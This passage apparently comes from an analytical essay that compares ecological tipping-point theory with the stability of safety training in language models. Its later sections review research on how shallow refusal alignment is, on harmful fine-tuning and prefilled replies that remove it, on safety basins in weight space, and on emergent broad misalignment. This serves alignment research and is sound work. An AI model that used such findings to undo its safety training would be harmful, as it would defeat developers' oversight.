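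The researchers then looked for warning signals. They kept at least 46 cultures at each dilution factor and measured their fluctuations for five days. Near the threshold, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose more than fourfold. Fluctuations stayed correlated for more than a week, up from under two days, and cultures took longer to return to their stable density.

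The fluctuations gave the earlier warning, beginning to grow substantially around a factor of 1,000, while the correlation time rose markedly only above 1,200. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, gave no warning, although some theorists had expected it to. Simulations suggested that even 46 cultures were too few to detect a change in it.

Few field ecologists have 46 copies of the system they study. Most have to estimate the same quantities from one long record, during which conditions keep changing.

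Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly in cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) grown under light strong enough to damage them. The population collapsed above a critical light level. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances the closer it was to that level, and the autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations rose. The researchers did not think these signals could predict when a collapse would happen, because chance plays too large a part. They suggested using them to rank systems roughly from resilient to fragile, which seems about as much as the experiment can support.

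*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports the largest test, which used two neighboring lakes in the United States. The researchers wanted to turn one lake from being full of small, plankton-eating fish to being dominated by largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. That lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in 2008 and 30 more in 2009, when the bass also produced about 1,300 young. They left the second lake unchanged as a reference because it already had plenty of bass.

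Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae is present, every five minutes. The researchers calculated the warning signals from daily values over the preceding 28 days. In 2009 and early 2010 the variance was often much higher in the manipulated lake than in the reference lake, and for several weeks the estimated recovery rate was close to zero. By about mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and algae. The signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

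The reference lake is the experiment's main strength, because weather would have affected both lakes. But the signals came more than a year before the transition ended, and by Carpenter and colleagues' own account it was already underway. They had also expected the algae and the animals that eat them to begin cycling as the food web reorganized, and cycles raise the variance whether or not a threshold is near. They acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism of the change, and they didn't remove the added bass to see whether the lake would return to its earlier state. A lake with a single resting state for each number of bass could have changed in the same way.

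### Missed warnings and false alarms

Critical slowing down depends on a gradual approach to a threshold. Paige and colleagues distinguish tipping in which changing conditions remove the attractor from tipping in which noise carries the system over a boundary that hasn't moved. In the second kind, the recovery rate doesn't fall beforehand, so it gives no warning. The same is true of a sudden shock, such as the disease that killed the Caribbean sea urchins. If conditions change too fast, the system may pass the threshold before anyone has collected enough data to see a trend. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed cases like these and concluded that some abrupt shifts happen without slowing, which itself sometimes occurs when no abrupt shift follows.

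A noise-driven jump can even produce a false warning that looks convincing afterwards. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that died out if they fell below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching and a correct method should have found no warning. By chance, 266 populations collapsed anyway. The researchers measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation in the period leading up to each collapse, using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. Many of the collapsing populations had a much stronger upward trend than the full set of simulations.

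This happens because a population far above its critical size tends strongly to return to its usual level. It rarely collapses, and does so only through a quick run of bad luck. During this run, each value is close to the one before it and far from the average, which raises both the autocorrelation and the variance even though the population's ability to recover has not changed. If someone forecast a collapse halfway through such a run, the most likely outcome would still be a return to normal.

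A well-known example of the fallacy in the title is *People v. Collins*, a criminal case that the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. An expert witness had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit. The prosecution treated this as nearly the same as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But among millions of people several might match, and the police had found the defendant by looking for a match. Likewise, chance collapses may be very rare among all populations but common in a collection of records chosen because they end in a collapse.

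Historical tests of warning signals usually begin with systems already known to have shifted. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested the signals on five well-studied freshwater systems, all of which had already shifted (Resource, 2017). A study like this can measure how often the signals fail to appear before a shift, but not how often they appear in systems that never shift.

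The false alarm rate matters a great deal if shifts are uncommon. Suppose 5 lakes in every 100 are about to shift, and a signal appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. It will appear in 4 lakes that shift and 19 that don't, so about five alarms in six will be false. A stricter cutoff reduces the false alarms but misses more real shifts. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured this trade-off in a simulation, a laboratory culture and a record of the ancient atmosphere. They found that variance and similar summary statistics can be unreliable even in the best case, and that fitting an explicit model of an approaching threshold did better. In the simulations of chance collapse, fitting such a model raised no false alarms in 266 cases, although the method's inventors don't consider it immune to the bias.

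Honeybee hives make a fairer field test because a beekeeper can follow many colonies at once and see which ones survive. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first examined whether a colony's recovery should slow before it collapses. They analyzed a family of models in which foraging bees die at a certain rate and the colony replaces them. As the death rate rises in these models, the healthy colony shrinks smoothly to zero, and its recovery slows as it does.

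They then simulated colonies with random disturbances to see how much data an observer would need. With 10,000 days of records, more than 27 years, the trends in variance and autocorrelation were statistically significant. But reliable detection required longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. Temperature records from real hives showed the expected trends, but these trends were poor at distinguishing colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, though still not well.

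Proverbio and colleagues blame noise that is less regular than the theory assumes, and the use of hive temperature, which is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. The health of an individual bee might be a better variable in theory, since the known interactions between nutrition, parasites and disease could give it two stable states, but any reliable way of measuring it kills the bee. The study covers one species and one kind of measurement, so it doesn't settle how well the signals would work elsewhere, but it does show that a real signal can be nearly useless for prediction. The 2023 study of nine long lake records points to a more basic problem, because many of the shifts that ecologists had hoped to predict were probably not critical transitions.

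### Slowing without a second state

A fall in the recovery rate, even if perfectly measured, does not show whether there is a second stable state. In the one-well system, dx/dt = −k(x − h), the recovery rate is k. Changing h moves the resting state without changing k, but something else might weaken the restoring force and so lower k. If k fell from 2 to 0.19, the autocorrelation and relative variance would go through exactly the values in the table above, but the system would still have only one stable state.

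Ordinary ecological models do this too. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, used a standard model of vegetation under grazing:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

V is the amount of vegetation, c is the grazing pressure and K is the most vegetation the land can support. With K = 10, the equation has two stable states when c is between about 1.79 and 2.60, and heavy grazing causes a sudden collapse. With K = 5.2, vegetation declines sharply but continuously, and the recovery rate still falls almost to zero. With K = 2, the decline is gradual and there is only one stable state at any grazing pressure. But the recovery rate still falls from 1 without grazing to 0.5 at c = 1 before rising again, so the variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall.

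If each animal instead eats in proportion to the vegetation, the equation becomes dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV. The vegetation then settles at K(1 − c) and recovers at a rate of 1 − c, and both reach zero at c = 1. An observer would see critical slowing down as grazing increased, but the vegetation would shrink smoothly to nothing and could grow back along the same path if grazing eased. The honeybee models have this kind of threshold. Dai and colleagues think a well-known experiment with water fleas in a deteriorating environment probably did too, although it is often cited as evidence of warning signals. Recovery also slows to zero when a steady population is about to start cycling, as predators and prey often do.

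The behavior of the state can help tell these cases apart. Kéfi and colleagues note that a population heading for a smooth extinction visibly shrinks towards zero, and one that is about to cycle overshoots and oscillates after each disturbance. A population may show little visible change before a sudden collapse. They still think slowing is worth monitoring where nobody expects a collapse, because it means the system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, whether or not it collapses. They also point out that the signals change gradually and have no absolute scale, so they show that a system has become more fragile but not how close it is to collapse.

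Supporters of the signals don't necessarily claim more than this. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Anticipating Critical Transitions*, call them indicators of proximity to a threshold, and a system can be near a threshold without having another stable state beyond it. In the yeast experiment, the researchers could link the threshold to a second stable state because they had already found both states by starting cultures at different densities. For cyanobacteria under strong light, the evidence for a second state came from a separate experiment, reported in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, which found that the population's path to recovery differed from its path to collapse.

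## The view that trained dispositions are shallow

Some AI researchers doubt that alignment training gives a language model a second basin. They think pre-training, the initial training on general text, creates one deep basin, and alignment training only pushes the model part of the way up its side.

To see what follows from this, let x again stand for a disposition, and put the pre-trained behavior at −1. During training,

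dx/dt = −2(x + 1) + a

where a is the push from the current training data. With a = 4, the model settles at +1. Nothing acts on the weights after training, so the finished model stays at +1 and can look as stable as one in a well of its own. If somebody then trains it on neutral data, which favor neither behavior, a is 0 and x slides back towards −1, passing 0 after about 0.35 time units. On flat ground x would stay at +1, and so would a model resting in a second well. Opposing data are much less informative, because a strong enough opposing push lowers x in all three cases.

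### How little training alignment needs

The view is worth taking seriously partly because alignment can require little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of those examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while alignment teaches it which style to use with users.

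Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, similarly found that fine-tuning typically added a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities. A few steps of further training on a relevant task restored an ability the wrapper had hidden. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper.

Critics have mostly attacked the hypothesis's claims about abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that style and formatting improve quickly with 100 examples, but that reasoning keeps improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that adding only the superficial part of alignment to a pre-trained model was enough for safety and for reducing toxic output, but not for math or factual questions. Refusal therefore seems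 to fit the hypothesis better than many other behaviors do.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the idea measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by asking how short a program can adapt a model to a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best results from a model that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and later training cut this by several orders of magnitude. They studied math, translation and instruction following, so their figures don't apply directly to refusal. A disposition that a short program can install also isn't necessarily easy to lose, because a small change can move a model into a stable basin.

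### The elasticity account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why pre-training should dominate. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store text, using −log₂ p bits for each token to which the model gave probability p. Better predictions make smaller files, so training a model on several datasets is like compressing them together. The largest dataset accounts for most of the total size, so the model fits it best.

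A small example shows where the dominance comes from. Suppose the pre-training data contain a million replies to harmful requests, of which 10% are refusals, and the alignment data contain 1,000 replies, all refusals. A model that fits the combined data perfectly refuses 10.09% of the time. Adding 100 replies that comply raises the model's average loss (the prediction error that training reduces) by about 0.0001 on the alignment data, but changes it by only a thousandth as much on the pre-training data. The two changes are inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets.

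Ji and colleagues derive this inverse relation for datasets with a Pareto distribution. They compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. In their theorem, the fit to both datasets changes in the same direction. But in the example, the fit to the pre-training data improves slightly, because a small change to a model that already minimizes the total loss can worsen its fit to one dataset only by improving its fit to the other. Correcting the direction does not alter the ratio between the sizes of the two changes.

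A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a model trained on all the data at once. Developers train on one dataset after another, and the latest one has a large effect. The model in the example refuses only about 10% of the time, so alignment would hardly have worked if dataset size alone decided behavior. The theorem makes a pull towards pre-training plausible, but only experiments can show whether it exists in real models.

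Ji and colleagues tested two claims, which they call elasticity when taken together. The first, resistance, is that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behavior. The second, rebound, is that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it returns toward its pre-trained behavior when trained in the opposite direction.

### Training forward and training back

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each pre-trained model on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each part. They then collected each checkpoint's answers to a separate set of prompts. Training forward meant training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, and training back meant training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers. If models tend to return to their pre-trained behavior, training back should be easier and its loss lower.

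The table gives the loss for training back from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 1, followed by the loss for training forward from 1 to 3.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

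Training back had the lower loss in all nine cases and in all 18 comparisons between neighboring checkpoints. The gap ranged from 0.1% to about 30%. On the safety data, the gap for Llama2-7B between checkpoints 1 and 3 was only about 1%.

A slope would produce this kind of asymmetry. In the equation above, a model at x = 0 rises at a speed of 2 under a push of +4 and falls at a speed of 6 under a push of −4, whereas on flat ground the two speeds would be equal. But the comparison requires equal pushes, and these runs used different answers as their targets. Unless a model memorizes the answers, their unpredictability limits how low its loss can go. If the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers, training back would have the lower loss even on flat ground. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers from the trained model's loss on them would test this.

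Even a clean asymmetry would show only that training moves a model between these checkpoints more easily in one direction than the other. It wouldn't show that a model returns to an earlier state without being trained to, because the model was trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers. All three checkpoints had also been through some fine-tuning, so no run in this experiment returned a model to its pre-trained state.

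To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples (favorable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline later leveled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pre-trained behavior.

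The fast fall fits a single well, in which a model moves faster the farther it is from the bottom. But opposing data could produce the same curve without any pull from pre-training, because a model has more to learn from data that differ more from its current behavior. The worse final scores don't fit the simple version of the view, in which the score is the only variable. In that version, a model that starts with a higher score can fall to the level of one that starts lower but can't fall below it, because once their scores match they would change identically. The two models must therefore differ in something besides the score.

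Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) theorize in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a model reverses faster if its earlier training made its answers more uniform. As they predicted, models that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned refusals in many styles, even when they compared models at the same safety rate.

Huang and colleagues also found traces of alignment after the behavior was gone. In one series of runs on Gemma-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe training answers was −1.38 before safety training. After 1,024 steps of safety training and then enough reverse training to return the safety rate to its starting level, it was still higher, at −1.04. These traces were also associated with faster retraining later. They conclude that a pull towards pre-training can't by itself explain the traces.

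Their experiments also showed the reverse, with misaligned models losing most of their misalignment after a few steps of benign training. This is compatible with a single well if the pre-trained model lies between the two extremes, but equally compatible with a model that shifts towards its most recent training data.

### Alignment in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, described another kind of shallowness, in which the predictions of aligned models differ from those of their pre-trained versions mostly in the first few tokens of a harmful reply. They compared the predictions at each position using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

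Those openings accounted for much of the aligned models' low rate of harm. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal, the rate of harmful replies from the pre-trained Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Alignment training can therefore achieve a low rate of harm by changing little except how replies begin. But when a reply got past its opening without a refusal, the aligned models often continued harmfully.

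*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem that explains the pattern. Under its assumptions, the training signal concentrates on early tokens, and the model's predictions for later tokens stay close to those of the pre-trained model throughout training.

Other training methods affect behavior further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When a reply had already started harmfully, this training cut the rate of harmful continuations from 42–57% to under 5%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer harmful openings and found that such training only moved the point of failure further into the reply. After 2,500 tokens, a simple classifier could still detect the harm from the model's internal activations, so the information needed to refuse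 was present even though the model usually didn't refuse.

More recent methods also change the later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that, on safety data, the trained model diverges strongly from the pre-trained model throughout the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but its method spreads the change over a phase in which the model assesses the request before deciding. It therefore seems that standard training often confines the change to the first few tokens, and that this can be avoided.

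How far into a reply a disposition extends is also different from the depth of its basin. A disposition could depend entirely on the first five tokens and still be hard to remove by further training. The two are somewhat related, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks changed the model's predictions most for the early tokens, and that limiting those changes preserved much of the model's safety.

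### Return without opposing data

The best evidence for a pull toward pre-trained behavior would be a model that returns to that behavior under neutral training. Qi and colleagues come close to testing this. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarization dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 23.4% of the time, up from 1.5%, while Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate barely changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%. After training on math problems, Llama's rate rose only to 3.3%. If the pull had a fixed strength, the change should not depend so heavily on the model and the subject, though these runs may also have moved the weights by different amounts.

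In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined which harmless examples cause the drift. They ranked 15,000 examples by gradient size, which is how strongly each one would change the aligned model's weights, and trained copies of the model on 3,000 examples from the top or the middle of the ranking. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the top group and to 5.8% with the middle group. The top group also left the model closer to its pre-trained version (KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18) and further from its aligned version (0.25, against 0.17). LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

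This is the most direct support for elasticity so far, since none of the data opposed safety. But the top examples were mostly tasks with short answers, while the aligned model tends to be wordy. Training on them may have pushed the model away from its aligned style and removed some of its safety as well. Larger gradients also move the weights further at each step, so a fairer test would compare models that had moved equally far.

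Huang and colleagues also found that safety declined under training on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. However, Alpaca wasn't a neutral choice, because they had already fine-tuned the models on it before the safety training. Training on it again may have pulled the models back towards that earlier fine-tuning.

Pre-training can have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pre-training data included positive writing about AI remained more aligned than others after the same later training, which included 2.15 million conversations. But this isn't evidence of a stable basin, because two models that start out different would still differ after identical training even if nothing pulled either one back toward its original disposition.

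### Predictions for the ecological tests

If pre-training makes the only well, the tests from ecology should come out as follows when researchers apply them to fine-tuning.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Discontinuity | As the share of alignment data slowly rises and falls, the disposition follows the same path both ways, apart from a lag that shrinks at lower speeds |
| Non-recovery | After any pulse, neutral training takes the model to its pre-trained behavior |
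| Divergence | Aligned and misaligned copies end up alike under the same neutral training |
| Random divergence | Runs that differ only by chance end up alike |
| Recovery rate | The model recovers from small pushes away from its pre-trained behavior, but not from small pushes away from its aligned behavior |
| Flickering | The disposition varies around one level and doesn't switch between two |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery may slow if the pull weakens, but no jump to another state follows |

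The recovery test is the most useful one for an aligned model. Suppose brief training on a small amount of opposing data lowers the model's refusal rate from 95% to 85%, and the researchers then switch to neutral data. If the disposition is shallow, as this view holds, the rate should keep falling. If it climbed back to 95% with several unrelated datasets that contained no refusals, the view would be wrong about that model.

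The predictions for prompts and activation steering are weaker, because neither changes the weights. At most, the view suggests that pushes towards pre-trained behavior should work at lower strengths, and have longer-lasting effects within a conversation, than pushes away from it.

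## The view that trained dispositions occupy basins

The opposing view is that alignment training gives a model a basin of its own. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If an aligned model's disposition is stable, models at nearby points should behave the same way. Researchers can check this by changing the weights directly and measuring the behavior.

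### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights, from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They drew a random direction in weight space and moved each model along it:

θ′ = θ + αd

Here θ is the original weights, d is the direction and α is the size of the step. They scaled d so that an α of 0.1 changed each layer by a tenth of its magnitude. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of replies that contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

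This rate hardly changed close to the original weights, but rose almost vertically further out. Peng and colleagues called the region before this rise the safety basin. All four models had one, though the basins differed in width and depth. Scores on tests of math, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them.

A broken model could also produce a sharp edge, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases and so counts as a successful attack. But the replies were still fluent where the attack success rate was high, so this explanation is less likely.

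The researchers summarize each basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the attack success rate over the perturbed models. They leave out any perturbed model that complies with every request, so a narrow basin with a perfectly sharp edge would score as high as a wide one. The score also depends on the prompt. Removing the default instructions from one Mistral model cut its score from 74 to 21, so a basin found under one set of instructions may be much weaker under another.

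Harmful fine-tuning easily took the models out of the basin. Ten harmful examples raised LLaMA2's attack success rate on a set of 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2%, and 100 examples raised it to 95.4%. When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the rate stayed at 0.2%.

### Wide in most directions, narrow in a few

Ten examples can do this because fine-tuning moves the weights along directions that affect refusal. If only d of a model's n directions affect refusal, a random step of length L moves the weights only about L√(d/n) along them. With d = 1,000 and n = 7 billion, that is about L/2,600, so a step taken entirely along those directions could be about 2,600 times shorter and have the same effect.

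Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left safety unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. In the most damaging direction, even a small change destroyed all the abilities they tested. The effects of fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The developer's further training followed a direction about as harmless as a random one, and training on Alpaca followed a more damaging one. Ten steps of training on harmful data destroyed safety but left math and coding intact.

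They also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores p on average when its weights carry random noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance D, the score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Qwen2.5-7B had a safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With these values the guarantee drops to 50% at a distance of 0.0038, while the noise itself typically moves 7 billion weights by a distance of about 250. The theorem holds for every direction, including the worst, and the price is that it covers only tiny changes.

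The flat interior is partly a result of how researchers score the model. Suppose a perturbation steadily lowers the probability of a refusal from 99% to 51%. A model that always picks the likelier reply will refuse throughout that range, then stop abruptly once the probability falls below 50%. Chen and colleagues find that the landscape is smooth when they score likelihoods instead of passes and failures. They argue the basin is more than a threshold effect, because inside it the model often words its answer differently and still gets it right. This shows the stability extends to meaning, but the model's margin of confidence could still be shrinking.

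To look for the dangerous directions, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtracted an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version and called the difference the "alignment direction". Moving the aligned model's weights further in this direction largely preserved safety, while moving them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning soon destroyed it. They concluded that the basin is narrow at right angles to the alignment direction. But random directions are also nearly at right angles to it, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate those well, so the harm must come from something more specific.

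To remedy this, they penalized all movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. Across training sets with up to 20% harmful data, the penalty cut harmful replies from an average of 21.5% to 4.1%. It may have worked mainly by keeping the weights close to their starting values, since it applies to almost every direction.

Harmless fine-tuning may also move a model in the dangerous directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that alignment depends on a few directions in which small changes matter a great deal. In their theory, training on an unrelated task starts at right angles to these directions but then curves into them. Early in training, movement along them grows with the square of training time and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. If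 the theory is right, ordinary training pushes a model out of the safe region, whereas a basin of attraction would pull it back.

### Whether a flat region pulls the weights back

All of these measurements show how far the weights can move before the behavior changes, but not whether the weights would move back. A flat plateau surrounded by cliffs would give the same results as a basin. The width of the safety basin is the largest disturbance that leaves the behavior unchanged, which is not the same as resilience.

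The word "basin" makes it easy to confuse attack success rate with training loss. The safe region looks like a valley on a graph of attack success rate, but training follows the slope of the loss on the current training data. If those data have nothing to do with harmful requests, a steep rise in attack success around the safe region need not keep the weights inside it.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found that some of the structure in a model's loss survives fine-tuning. They mapped how a LLaMA3 model's loss varied around its weights before and after training on a general task. The pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general data. They used this surviving structure to restore safety in several models. Because the recovery came from further training against harmful examples, it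 isn't evidence of a restoring force.

Random noise during training can make a flat region attractive. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this with a loss of the form

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

Along the line x = 0 the loss is zero for every y, so there is no force on y. But training uses small random batches of data, and the resulting noise keeps moving x away from 0. The same displacement in x raises the loss more where g(y) is large, because the valley's sides are steeper there. The noise therefore produces an average force on y of −(T/2)g′(y)/g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. (Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of ½, which doesn't affect their argument.) If g(y) = 1 + y², small displacements from y = 0 shrink on average at a rate of T, and without noise they don't shrink.

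The researchers tested the idea on networks that classify small images. Pairs of trained networks had paths of low, nearly constant loss between them, but the curvature was higher in the middle of each path than at its ends. When they started a network partway along a path and kept it on the path during training, it drifted back to the nearest end. It drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which increase the noise in training.

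The networks did recover where the loss was nearly flat, but the researchers had to constrain them to the path because they otherwise drifted in other directions. The force also depends on the loss that training is currently reducing, so it would protect refusal only if the changes that weaken refusal also made that loss more sharply curved.

To test whether a language model's weights recover after being disturbed, researchers could track their distance to the edge of the safety basin. The refusal rate wouldn't show this, because it is about the same everywhere inside the basin. Researchers could repeatedly push the weights by a third of the initial distance to the edge, each time in a new random direction, and train on neutral data for a while after each push. If the weights recover each time, they will stay in the basin however many pushes there are. If they don't, the pushes add up. Random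 directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the total distance grows with the square root of the number of pushes, and about the ninth would reach the edge. Giving a second copy the same neutral training without the pushes would show how much the training itself changes the distance.

### Barriers between identically trained models

A barrier in the training loss would be better evidence of separate basins, because training does follow the slope of that loss. To look for one, researchers take two trained models, A and B, and mix their weights:

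θ = wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B

As w goes from 0 to 1, the mixture wA + (1 − w)B moves in a straight line from model B to model A. The barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two models' losses, wL(A) + (1 − w)L(B). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines two models as linearly mode connected if their losses are about equal and the barrier between them is about zero.

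The two-well system has such a barrier. With h = 0, x moves downhill on the potential x⁴/4 − x²/2, which equals −0.25 at both wells and 0 at the boundary between them, so the barrier height is 0.25. The one-well system has no barrier between any two points.

Barriers can also arise just because two networks do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, so that averaging their weights scrambles both. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connections typically appear only if the networks shared early training or someone has rearranged their neurons to match. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model share nearly all of their training, so a barrier between them is more surprising.

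Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such barriers between copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training data. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

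The copies did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, but their scores differed on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The lawyer thanked the doctor" doesn't imply "The doctor thanked the lawyer", but a model that only compares words will predict that it does. Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on such sentences and the five that did worst, and mixed the weights of pairs of these copies. Copies within each group were well connected to one another, but there were large barriers between the two groups.

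They then measured the barriers between all the copies and sorted them into clusters without using the shortcut scores. Models in the larger cluster took account of sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered collections of words. A model's cluster predicted its shortcut score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. They found similar clusters on a task about paraphrases. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlying models were extremely rare.

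They also followed the paraphrase models as training continued. Models near the border of the shortcut cluster drifted towards the other cluster, while models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. We would expect this if there were two basins, and it rules out the simplest alternative, that the shortcut models only needed more training.

This is the closest match to the ecologists' random-divergence test among the experiments on trained networks, since identically treated copies ended up in different states by chance alone. Juneja and colleagues also checked whether the copies' neurons were arranged in different orders and found that they already matched, so the barriers are probably real. But the border between the clusters was gradual, and models near it had intermediate shortcut scores. The researchers also did not push a settled model partway towards the other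 cluster to see whether it would return. Curved paths of low loss may also lead around a barrier, although noise could keep models from following them, as it did with the image classifiers.

The basins are also specific to the training data. If a developer switches to other data, the loss changes and the barrier may disappear. The result makes it plausible that fine-tuning can have more than one attractor, but nobody has shown this for refusal in a modern chat model.

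### Broad misalignment as the easier solution

Emergent misalignment raises a similar question about which state training reaches. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning only to give bad medical advice or by becoming harmful in general. In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that the broad change is easier to induce than the narrow one.

Three measurements would connect this claim to basins. The first is efficiency, which is how low the training loss gets for a given amount of change in the weights. The second is stability, which is how little the loss rises when researchers add noise to the weights. The third, and most informative, is whether the model stays narrow after a constraint is lifted. Researchers would first train a model with a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, so that it learned only the narrow behavior, then remove the penalty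 and continue training on the same data. If the model became broadly misaligned, the narrow state would not be an attractor under those data. If it stayed narrow despite small pushes in the broad direction, both states might be attractors.

Other experiments suggest that the narrow state is at least hard to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules with one model and one subject, and none gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to an untouched model produced broad misalignment. Fine-tuning therefore seems to use something the model already had, which would explain why the broad change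 is easy to learn. These results don't establish that a model would return to the broad state after a disturbance.

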